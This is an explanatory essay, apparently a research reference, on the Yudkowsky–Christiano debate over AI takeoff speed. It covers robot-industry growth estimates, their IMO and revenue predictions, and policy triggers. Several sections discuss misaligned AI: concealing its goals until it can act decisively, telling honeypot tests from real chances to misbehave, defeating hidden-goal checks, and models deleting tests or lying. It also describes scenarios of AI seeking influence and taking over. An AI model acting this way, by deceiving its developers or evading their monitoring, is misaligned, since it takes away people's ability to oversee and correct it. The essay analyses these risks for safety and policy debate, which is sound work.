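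The concealment argument is weaker for today's industry than it first appears, because AI companies replace their models every few months. An AI with goals of its own might often have to act early or lose its chance. It could still wait if it expected its successors to share its goals, or if it had escaped and nobody could retire it. Rivals' progress would also push it to hurry. Yudkowsky guessed in *AGI Ruin* that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

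Karnofsky thinks there will probably be some warning signs, but he doubts they will be enough. He compares AIs to people living under a government they hate, who mostly avoid doomed attacks and then rise up quickly when they see others will join them. Yudkowsky compares the situation to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nobody had flown a small plane into a building a year earlier and killed a tenth as many people, and if somebody had, the world would not have responded a tenth as strongly.

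### Would somebody catch a weaker AI first?

If there are many AIs, some may misjudge their chances and act too soon, but whether this is likely to give warning depends on how correlated their mistakes are. Suppose 1,000 systems would like to act secretly, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly believing that nobody can see it. If their mistakes are independent, about ten will act too soon, and the chance that none does is about 0.004%. But the systems may all be copies of one model, with the same judgment. In the extreme case, either all of them make the mistake or none does, and there is a 99% chance of no warning.

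People also have to understand what they have caught. Yudkowsky expects an early AI to understand its situation only partly and to avoid some of what its operators would object to. He thinks the operators would probably be pleased that it had learned to behave. If they did recognise the danger and stop, he expects another group to carry on. Christiano agrees in part. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepts that there may be no "fire alarm" for dangerous AI and that the world might respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the risk.

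Current models misbehave where people can see it. Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post that re-examines Yudkowsky's essay, say that earlier models sometimes got software to pass its tests by deleting them, and that newer models do this less often. They say today's leading models still tend to aim for the appearance of success, and some have seen this themselves. One recalls that OpenAI's o3 had a reputation for lying.

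These failures are some evidence against the idea that AI systems will look well-behaved until they strike. The models deceived their users even though the deception was easy to detect. But they seem to have been cutting corners on the task at hand, with no long-term plan that getting caught would ruin. These cases therefore don't show that an AI with such a plan would be as easy to catch.

One commenter pointed out that Anthropic's checks for hidden goals in its models rely substantially on evidence that the models can't yet conceal such goals. That evidence becomes less reliable as models improve, and the commenter thought the company's published assessments already showed that it was becoming less sure of its results. This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted, since the checks work while an AI can hide only part of what it does and start to fail as it approaches the point where he thinks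 it would act.

Developers can try to make the AI less certain that an opportunity is real by setting up false ones, in which it seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved, and watching what it does. If nine out of ten apparent opportunities are tests and the AI can't tell which, acting on the first one gets it caught 90% of the time. Another commenter thought such methods would help for a while, but compared them to protecting a house from a thief who keeps getting cleverer and is allowed to keep trying. The crucial skill is telling a test from a real opportunity, and gradual improvement in it could produce the sudden change in behaviour that Yudkowsky describes.

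### How fast robots and factories could multiply

If molecular machines are impractical and an AI can't rely on people, it will need ordinary industry that runs without human help. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly such an industry could grow. Damon Binder, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), assumed that AI can do all human cognitive work and can therefore control robots, but that nobody invents any new technology.

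Binder used the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, together with the equipment each industry holds. He used these to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy with robot workers could reproduce itself. Physical output would double in about a year, or well under two years allowing for construction time. Today's economy can't do this because new factories would have nobody to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Robots would remove that limit cheaply. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour costing $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

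| Assumption | Time for physical output to double |
| --- | --- |
| Reinvest as much as possible, with 2017 methods | About 1 year |
| Allow for construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Reinvest only half of output | 20 months |
| Stop burning fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

Growth would start much more slowly than this, because there are very few suitable robots now. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years and the second to take two. Total output would take several years to double, and in that time yearly robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions.

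He considers a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. This is reasonable for his purpose of showing that the explosion would happen eventually, but a few years could easily determine which takeoff comes first.

A decisive act that needs a large robot industry seems to guarantee Christiano's order, because building the industry is itself economic growth. The next table tests this with invented starting figures. World output is $100 trillion, a fully automated sector makes up 0.1% of it and doubles every year, and everything else grows by 3% a year:

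| Year | Automated sector | World output | World growth over the past year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $0.8 trillion | $110 trillion | 3.4% |
| 5 | $3.2 trillion | $119 trillion | 4.4% |
| 7 | $13 trillion | $136 trillion | 7.9% |
| 9 | $51 trillion | $182 trillion | 19% |
| 10 | $102 trillion | $237 trillion | 30% |

By year 5 the automated sector is about as large as the economy of France, but world growth is still 4.4%. If that is enough industry for an AI to keep power without people, it could act decisively before the economy appears to boom. An AI that needed an industry as large as the whole present world economy would have to wait until year 10, when growth would already be explosive. Even then, it could act about three months before the four-year doubling finished.

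The table values everything at constant prices. Binder does not convert his physical estimates into world output, because goods would become so cheap that the conversion would mean little. Official growth figures might therefore rise even later than in the table.

People would almost certainly notice an automated industry the size of France's economy, even if it barely changed world growth. Most of its factories would probably belong to companies that had built them to make money. An AI could then prepare openly by doing the work it was assigned, and its owners would learn that they had lost control only when it stopped following their instructions.

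## What each side predicted and how the predictions have fared

In 2021 Yudkowsky said AI progress since 2015 had gone even further towards his side of the old argument with Hanson than he had expected. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's views, to the extent that they predicted anything about those years, had been much more wrong than right. Both were judging in hindsight, so Christiano proposed that they write down predictions and see who did better.

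### Why bets were hard to find

Yudkowsky and Christiano found very little to bet on, because both forecast the next few years mostly by extending current trends. Christiano offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply".

They also track different indicators. Christiano wanted to bet on revenue, investment and benchmark scores, but Yudkowsky cared much less about revenue and investment. Christiano argued that if the world can end out of nowhere, AI products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this because he thinks regulation would keep most such products off the market, so their absence doesn't count against his view.

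The larger problem is that Yudkowsky's model can be confirmed only shortly before the world ends. Christiano could collect on a bet as soon as AI made world output grow by 10% in a year, but if that never happened, Yudkowsky would win only when it was too late to use the winnings. Christiano tried to get around this in the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the post in which he recorded their one real bet. He gave a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky would win as soon as four such years had become impossible, for example if growth jumped to 50% from less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying. The test is also weaker than his doubling criterion, since four years of 10% growth make the economy only 46% larger.

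A single bet would provide little evidence for either side. Yudkowsky expects surprises more often than Christiano does, but he can't say which ones, so they would differ by a few percentage points on each of many unlikely events. Christiano gave the example of eight events, to each of which he assigned a probability of 4% and Yudkowsky 12%. If none happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of two, and if one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of roughly one and a half.

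Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up with one development that would favour each side. A large rise in economic growth would favour Christiano's view, and early success by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad would favour Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky called this a "pretty bare portfolio".

### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for people under 20. Contestants get three problems in each of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, and each problem is worth seven points. Yudkowsky thought programs for proving theorems had a lot of untapped potential. He said he would not be surprised if they made headlines in 2023 and won an Olympiad gold medal in 2024.

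Christiano at first gave this about a 1% chance, and less than 4% by the end of 2025. After checking some past contests, he found that four correct answers out of six win a gold medal more often than he had remembered, and he raised his estimate to 8% for a gold medal at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. He gave a separate 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of them. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases he counted problem 3.

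Yudkowsky reached his figure more casually. After hearing that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of success by 2025 at about 8%, with a median date of 2039, he said his own probability was at least 16% because he felt other people were too confident. He later described this as doubling the Metaculus figure. Neither he nor Christiano, who based his number on old exam papers, used a model of takeoff.

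In February 2022 Christiano wrote down how he would change his mind if an AI won gold:

- His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%.
- His probability of a hard takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%, because the result would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than the steady growth of machine learning does.
- Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit as a forecaster.

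He said he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, and not at all if it won silver or bronze.

A bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of one view over another. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so success would be one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Christiano had given failure a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, so failure would favour Christiano's view by a factor of about 1.10, or 0.13 bits.

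The bet was fair, though it looks lopsided because Christiano was very likely to win a little and Yudkowsky had a small chance of winning a lot. Whichever man was right about the probability could expect to gain only 0.04 or 0.05 bits, so he would have needed at least 20 similar bets to expect to gain a whole bit.

Christiano originally wrote that someone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. A reader thought 1.05 times as much was more reasonable, since neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano moved the claim to a footnote and agreed that not updating much either way would be reasonable.

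### The result

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for gold. The olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, and five human contestants got full marks (Dawn, 2025). Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

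Christiano had already stated his conditions for conceding in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold page where people could bet play money on the question. The company had to build the AI before the contest and could not adjust it after seeing the problems. The AI had to keep to the human time limits, could write its proofs in ordinary language, and got no credit for partial answers. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. A commenter under his original post reports that Christiano confirmed the result and that Manifold paid out to those who bet yes.

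Yudkowsky therefore won the bet on the gold medal, but Christiano was right that no AI would solve the hardest problem in time, partly because of how he defined "hardest". In 2024 Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which very few contestants managed. But Christiano's definition made problem 3 the hardest that year, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof did not solve problem 3, and it took days to produce some of its other answers.

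AI solved all six problems a year after the bet ended. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks in July 2026, as did seven of the 666 human contestants.

| Olympiad | Best AI score out of 42 | Problems solved | Medal standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 28 | 4 | Silver |
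| 2025 | 35 | 5 | Gold |
| 2026 | 42 | 6 | Gold, with full marks |

Christiano predicted in 2021 that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He took Yudkowsky's view to imply a quick leap from much worse than people to much better. AI solved one more problem each year, which is about as steady as progress on a six-problem exam can look, but it still went from a silver medal to a perfect score in only two years. Christiano was wrong about the date, but the scores rose in steps, much as he would have expected. However, there are only three scores, and the exam's difficulty changes from year to year.

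### How much the bet showed

Christiano had warned that the bet would be weak evidence about their main disagreement. He called it a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He said it would not test how well trends predict progress, because there was hardly any trend to extend, or whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. He also said it had little to do with whether companies invest heavily in economically important AI before a takeoff, because theorem proving makes little money.

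This is hard to reconcile with his promise to raise his probability of a hard takeoff by 20 percentage points. Moving from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 2.3, which is an update of more than one bit. His forecast depends mostly on smoothness and investment, so a result that is weak evidence about either should not shift it that much. His warning also became less accurate over time. By 2025 the winning systems were language models from two of the world's best-funded developers, and OpenAI said it had built its system with general methods and had not designed it for the olympiad. The field was no longer neglected, and progress was still faster than he had expected.

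Christiano, who had attended the 2008 olympiad, said in a comment on Manifold that he had made the common mistake of overestimating how hard tasks are in a subject one knows. Yudkowsky had also picked the question on which they disagreed most, which made it more likely that Christiano was wrong. Christiano pointed out that he had raised his estimate within a week without seeing any new AI, so part of his mistake was about exams rather than AI. But he said public AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, which he thought mattered more than his bias. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky with an easy exam, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems.

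The 2025 exam was a poor test. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems the systems solved were rated 5 to 25, while Problem 6 was rated 50, a rating Chen had given to only two other olympiad problems since 2000. An AI that could solve problems rated 25 would have got the same score as one that could solve problems rated 45.

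In May, Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. So the gold medals did not reveal any new ability. Epoch AI does consider the systems more reliable than before, since they wrote five proofs without a logical gap and had only one attempt at each problem.

This weakens the result as evidence of a jump, but it doesn't make Christiano's original forecast more accurate. If AI already had the necessary ability before the contest, it had improved more since 2021 than he expected, and the exam only made this public. At most, I would conclude from the bet that AI can improve smoothly and still reach milestones earlier than forecast.

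### Coding assistants, investment and Nvidia

Yudkowsky and Christiano also made several predictions in 2021 without betting on them.

They disagreed about Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had just released. Christiano thought it was almost useless, but expected coding assistants to improve steadily and to speed up programming "very significantly before the end times". He guessed that Codex's annual income would quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky thought he would have little right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

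Christiano was right about the improvement, and Claude now writes most of the new code at Anthropic. But his income forecast was far too low. At one doubling a year, $10 million in 2022 would have become $80 million in 2025. In November 2025 the company behind a single coding assistant, Cursor, said it was earning more than $1 billion a year. Yudkowsky gets little credit for this because he named no figure. He did say that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as coding assistants or AI companions, and coding was a good choice.

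Yudkowsky said that the trillions in investment and revenue Christiano expected sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. He thought investment would rise that far only if AI, like Bitcoin, offered a way to make enormous profits that governments could not block.

By 2025 a few American technology companies were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, largely on data centres for AI. At that rate they would spend a trillion within a few years. This goes against Yudkowsky's expectation, and regulators have done little to stop it. But the spending is only part of the scenario he objected to, in which AI earns trillions across the economy, and AI revenue is still far below that. The investment could also fail to pay off. If developers reach superintelligence before the revenue arrives, he will have been right about the order despite being wrong about the spending.

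Christiano's worst prediction was about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use. He thought Nvidia was selling them at about ten times their cost and could not keep doing so because Google was catching up, so he expected it to fall behind other companies that stood to gain from AI. He had made this bet with his own money the year before and lost, because his semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. In 2024 Nvidia became the most valuable listed company in the world.

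The mistake matters because Christiano's model assumes that rivals close a gap quickly when there is a lot of money in doing so. Yudkowsky remarked at the time that Nvidia's lead sounded "pretty un-Paul-ish", though he declined to make his own prediction about Nvidia. If a chip company can stay ahead for years during an investment boom, perhaps an AI laboratory can too, but a chip and the software written for it are harder to copy than an idea for training AI.

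### What revenue says about takeoff

In 2023 Christiano argued that the growth of AI revenue was already evidence for slow takeoff. He expects revenue to reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so it has to pass every lower level first. On the fast view, takeoff could come at one of those lower levels, which he suggested could be anywhere from $10 million a year (about what ten people in a basement might earn) to $10 trillion.

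Suppose the fast view spreads its probability evenly over the six powers of ten in that range. Revenue then has a two-thirds chance of reaching $1 billion before takeoff, because four of the six powers of ten lie above that level. Under the slow view, the chance is nearly 1. So if revenue passes $1 billion before takeoff, the evidence favours slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. In general, if revenue passes 10ˣ dollars before takeoff, the factor is 6 / (13 − x). The last column below starts from the one-in-three chance that Christiano formerly gave fast takeoff, but the column is not his.

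| AI revenue per year | Chance of getting this far, on the fast view | Factor favouring slow takeoff | Chance of fast takeoff, starting from one in three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 67% | 1.5 | 25% |
| $10 billion | 50% | 2 | 20% |
| $50 billion | 38% | 2.6 | 16% |
| $100 billion | 33% | 3 | 14% |
| $1 trillion | 17% | 6 | 8% |

Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023 and would reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. That was a good forecast, since OpenAI's annualised revenue alone passed $10 billion in 2025. By his reasoning, the evidence now favours slow takeoff by more than two to one.

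He saw that no evidence could count in the other direction until the end, and thought this was just how the evidence works. If Alice expects the world to end on the last day of the year, and Bob thinks it could end on any day, Bob's view becomes less likely each day the world doesn't end.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks a fast takeoff is likely, replied that his view implies no such prediction. He doesn't regard language models as early versions of the AI that will take off, so he would estimate their revenue separately, from what they can do and how large their markets are. He compared Christiano's procedure to trying to derive the half-life of tritium from the law of conservation of energy and, when that failed, assuming that the law predicted every possible half-life equally.

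Byrnes also thought the early evidence was worthless because everybody could have predicted it. The translation industry was worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s, so nobody reasonable would have said that AI had to take off to earn $1 billion.

Christiano answered that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is also predicting that other AI won't transform the world first, so Byrnes must expect revenue from other AI to stop growing at some level. If Byrnes was sure that level was between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, nothing so far would count against him. But Christiano asked why revenue could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

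Byrnes is right that Christiano chose the even spread on his behalf, and the figures depend on that choice. If we accept Byrnes's point about translation and start the range at $1 billion, passing $10 billion favours slow takeoff by a factor of only 4/3, and passing $100 billion by a factor of 2. The evidence is then weaker, but an industry's growth past each level where it might have stopped is still some evidence that it won't stop at the next.

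The argument also leaves out time. Going from $100 billion to $30 trillion a year is a 300-fold increase, which takes about five years if revenue triples every year and about eight if it doubles. Revenue can follow Christiano's path exactly and still be trillions short when superintelligence arrives. He acknowledged this exception, saying that the most realistic way to believe in fast takeoff without predicting anything about current AI was to expect general AI so soon that revenue had no time to grow.

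### If superintelligence is only a few years away

Others have since turned that exception into an argument. In a forum discussion of OpenAI's o3, a model announced in December 2024, one commenter predicted that takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, and thought recent progress made this more likely. The commenter expects output to double within a year once superintelligence exists, so a slow takeoff would require weaker AI to be widely used for long enough to double the economy first. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there isn't enough time for that.

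In a later discussion, another participant pointed out that no such doubling had happened and that AI had hardly affected world output. Someone replied that takeoff had already begun in an unexpected form, with AI that is better than most people at some things and is speeding up programming and mathematics. The first participant answered that Christiano had predicted a world already transformed by the time very powerful AI arrived, so if takeoff had begun in a world that still looked ordinary, it was the kind Christiano calls fast. This participant did not think that takeoff had begun or would come soon.

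The argument is strong, but growth doesn't have to be fast in all four years. The following table is this reference's own. It shows how fast the economy would have to grow in the rest of a four-year period that began with some years of ordinary 3% growth:

| Years of ordinary growth at the start | Growth needed in each remaining year |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 19% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 83% |

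A two-year boom could therefore complete the doubling, so the four-year period might already have started unnoticed. But growth of 37% a year is much faster than people usually imagine when they hear "slow takeoff". The boom would also have to begin at least two years before the first one-year doubling starts, for example by January 2028 if that doubling started in January 2030.

A writer in the discussion of o3 replied that the world might be almost exactly on the borderline. The writer used Nvidia's market value as a very loose stand-in for the wealth that AI creates, and assumed that this wealth earns a return of 4–5% a year. The writer estimated that if Nvidia's value kept doubling or tripling every year, a four-year doubling of output would just finish before the first one-year doubling, but that it would not if the value quadrupled or grew faster. The writer admitted that the measure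 was certainly wrong and the arithmetic probably was too. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn later, so it can rise for years before output does.

The same writer suspected that a fast takeoff would never appear in the statistics, because output would stop being a meaningful measure before anyone had collected the data. That would make Christiano's criterion hard to check afterwards, but his forecast would still be wrong, because he predicted a doubling that people would live through and notice.

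Short timelines can therefore produce the order Yudkowsky predicted without any of the causes he gave for it, such as a secret prototype or a leap in AI's ability. How much this should count against Christiano depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive within a few years, and he now thinks that is quite likely unless developers slow down.

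## Whether the order changes what should be done

Christiano cares about the order because people planning for powerful AI have to picture the world they will be acting in. In 2018 he wrote that he imagined their plans playing out in a world AI had already thrown into turmoil. He thought his opponents imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Governments would have had years of experience with powerful AI in the first world, whereas in the second the staff of one laboratory might be the only people able to act.

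Yudkowsky thinks an earlier boom would not change the outcome. In a 2021 discussion of takeoff with Christiano, he imagined a company making a lot of money from superhuman translation for six months before the dangerous system arrived, and said that everyone would still die. Nobody would learn how to give a far more capable AI the right goals by profiting from translation. He expected sensible developers to hold back a transformative AI until it could protect the world, and he expected another group to build the dangerous version if that took much longer than six months.

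Even so, Yudkowsky saw some value in a warning. Christiano said he cared a lot about the last six months before the end, and Yudkowsky replied that he did too, since he might have worked out something to do by then. So they disagree mostly about how much people could achieve with extra time, which depends on how governments react to alarm and how hard it is to make AI safe.

### Does alarm produce good policy?

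When Christiano predicted that people would probably already be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived, Yudkowsky asked whether he meant the way they were freaking out about Covid-19. The pandemic came in fairly predictable waves, yet the American drug regulator continued to move slowly. People can be frightened while politicians never discuss the measures that would help most. Yudkowsky added that his complaint applied to the whole essay, not specifically to takeoff speed. He thought Christiano was imagining the public reacting as his own friends would.

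Christiano later conceded much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that in 2019 he had given humanity about a 50% chance of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and that Covid-19 had lowered his confidence. He also accepted that a policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were obvious and countries had less to gain by cheating.

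Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, used the pandemic to test how governments respond to warnings. He had advised people to practice for AI by seeking a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Only a few researchers wanted to do this work, often with public money, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people, but governments still did not ban it. Soares concluded that they would be even less likely to restrain AI, which has a rich industry behind it and dangers that are harder to explain.

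Readers offered counterexamples. Governments fixed the Y2K computer bug before it did much harm, helped to secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, and track asteroids. One reader who had worked on British policy during the pandemic concluded that policy was easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, and quoted Yudkowsky's argument that nuclear weapons would have been much harder to control if they had produced gold, and had ignited the atmosphere only when somebody raised the output past an unknown level.

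That comparison suggests that a boom would give people far more evidence of what AI can do, but would also give companies, investors and governments far more to lose by slowing down.

The events of 2026 are a better test than Covid-19, because they concern AI itself. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. In September Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House said that Congress could not rush. Eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

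By early December the proposals were much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and reported that the White House had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. None of the three bills had become law. Yudkowsky was right that alarm does not quickly produce laws, but the alarm did change what politicians were willing to propose. It also came before any boom on the scale Christiano predicts, so an economic takeoff isn't the only possible warning.

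### What people could do with weaker AI

Christiano's best argument that extra time would help is that AI could do some of the safety research. He expects AI to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he thinks, it should also be able to speed up safety research greatly. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people get only one chance with the first AI able to take over, but thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures beforehand.

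AI that speeds up all research equally would not be enough, though. Suppose that without AI's help, developers are five years from building a dangerous AI and eight years from knowing how to make it safe. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, the dangerous AI arrives in 15 months and the safety work takes two years. For the safety work to be done in time, AI would have to make it 6.4 times as fast, or developers would have to delay the dangerous AI by nine months.

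Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving the underlying safety problem, so an economic boom could go on for years without forcing anyone to solve it. But a boom would give researchers outside the leading laboratory useful AI to work with. If a decisive act came first, the only people with good AI assistants might be the developers of the dangerous system, and they might have them for only a few weeks.

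If growth comes first, several companies and countries will probably have comparable AI systems, which makes it harder for any one of them to seize control. One reader of Christiano's 2018 post thought this could make matters worse. After a slow takeoff, a safe AI might have to compete with unsafe superintelligent systems already in use, whereas after a very fast one it would only have to be capable enough to stop people from building an unsafe AI. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier, and that some plans would work in only one of them.

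### Losing control while getting richer

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how people could lose control during a boom. It is easier to train AI to pursue things people can measure than things they care about. A police force's AI could, for instance, reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. In Christiano's scenario, people notice and correct such problems at first, but as AI becomes more capable and the economy more complicated, they can no longer tell whether their corrections work.

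People get richer for a while in this story, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Some countries slow AI down, but they soon fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that they have lost control.

The second half of the essay describes a more violent scenario. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well to gain more of it. Companies and governments come to depend on them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some of the systems to fail, and others stop cooperating because they expect to do better in the chaos. Generals might give an order and find that nobody carries it out. Christiano warns that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to act.

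Carl Shulman objected in the comments that the essay could mislead readers into thinking there would be no robot armies. A journalist had already read the essay as a story about people becoming irrelevant. Shulman thought AI systems in this world would end up controlling most military power, so people could not win even if they united. Another commenter, Wei Dai, argued that a boom could concentrate power, because AI-run companies could merge more easily than human ones if their AIs became copies of one another. He argued that countries that allowed this would outcompete others, until one AI ran a whole economy. Christiano replied that this would add to the danger he was describing.

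Economic growth coming first therefore doesn't guarantee safety. In this scenario, people may pass the point of no return even if the economy meets Christiano's doubling criterion, perhaps without knowing when. He does think a faster takeoff would make these problems worse, because they would arise inside one laboratory and people would have less time to respond.

### When a short lead becomes decisive

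Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if takeoff resembled the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough to defeat everyone else. He reasoned that a three-year lead would be enough if progress were 10 times as fast, and a lead of about four months if it were 100 times as fast.

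The table shows this with an invented laboratory that is six months ahead of its rivals when progress starts to speed up:

| Pace of progress | A constant six-month lead is worth | If its stock of secret ideas stays the same, rivals catch up in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 6 months of ordinary progress | 6 months |
| 10 times as fast | 5 years | 18 days |
| 60 times as fast | 30 years | 3 days |

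The middle column shows Kokotajlo's original argument. The last column illustrates the "big mistake" he acknowledges in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had assumed that a laboratory could stay six months ahead just by keeping its secrets, but the same secrets give it a shorter lead as rivals speed up.

He compares two laboratories to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. The laboratories follow this pattern if each relies entirely on its own secret discoveries. If 90% of their progress comes from published research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

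Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano doubted that a company could, because it would need chips, power and other goods from the rest of the economy, and if it kept its inventions to itself it would grow more slowly than rivals that traded. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo answered that the company would not have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying, and that the company's own AI systems might already control the company.

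Automated research makes the corrected argument more worrying. If a laboratory's unreleased models do most of its research, more of its progress comes from discoveries that rivals can't use. It might then stay the same number of months ahead while each month of lead became more valuable, as in the middle column. Even a boom shared by many companies could end with one of them far ahead.

### Regulation, a halt or a single act

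People who expect growth first tend to favour gradual measures, none of which has to be decisive on its own. Governments can require tests, learn from accidents and tighten the rules as AI improves. Christiano thinks safe AI systems could also help by demonstrating the danger convincingly and by taking up economic opportunities that an unsafe AI might otherwise use to grow very quickly.

Yudkowsky has argued for a "pivotal act", in which a group uses a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, for instance by disabling their chips. The plan suits a world where one laboratory gets far ahead while governments are still unprepared. Christiano objects that any AI able to do this could also let its owners dictate a new world order, so governments would see it as a threat to their existence and respond strongly. He thinks ordinary political persuasion is more likely to work,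 although he admits restricting powerful computers would be an unusual political success.

Others want to stop development altogether. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, by a writer outside MIRI, says that this is MIRI's aim and that MIRI expects it to fail but considers every other strategy worse. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Kokotajlo and several co-authors prefer a delay. Under their plan, *AI 2040*, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about AI research so that neither feels forced to race.

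The order matters even to someone who wants a halt. If a decisive act could come first, governments would have to agree to stop while the economy still looks ordinary. If growth comes first, they will have seen more evidence, but they will be trying to stop an industry that earns trillions. In either case, the best time for a halt may therefore be before the boom. Christiano warned in 2018 against choosing a separate plan for each simple scenario, because the real world is likely to be messier than any of them. He trusted a plan more if it worked in several scenarios.

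### What should trigger a rule?

A rule can take effect when AI changes the economy or when a model shows a dangerous ability. Suppose that a government has passed one rule of each kind in advance. The economic rule applies after a full year of boom growth. The capability rule applies when tests find a level of ability that AI reaches one year before it can act decisively. The next table applies both to the four examples from the start, where g is the gap between the two kinds of AI, p is the preparation time and d is the diffusion lag:

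| g | p | d | Decisive act | Economic rule applies | Capability rule applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | year 3 | year 6, three years too late | year 1, two years before the act |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | year 8 | year 4, four years before the act | year 5, three years before |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | year 4 | year 3, one year before | year 2, two years before |
| −1 | ½ | 2 | half a year before the clock starts | year 3, three and a half years too late | 18 months before the act |

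The capability rule always gives a warning of p plus one year, however slowly businesses adopt AI. The economic rule gives more warning only in the second example, which has Christiano's order. But the economic rule relies on a doubling of world output, which nobody can hide. The capability rule requires somebody to know which ability comes a year before the dangerous one, and to test for it before the AI learns to hide it.

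OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of proposals from April 2026, includes an economic trigger that would automatically expand cash payments, training and wage insurance when disruption from AI passed set thresholds. This is a sensible way to help people who lose their jobs, but it would do nothing about an AI that acted before those jobs disappeared. Governments would also have to set the thresholds in advance, but Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged that many of the company's ideas would become politically possible only after severe disruption.

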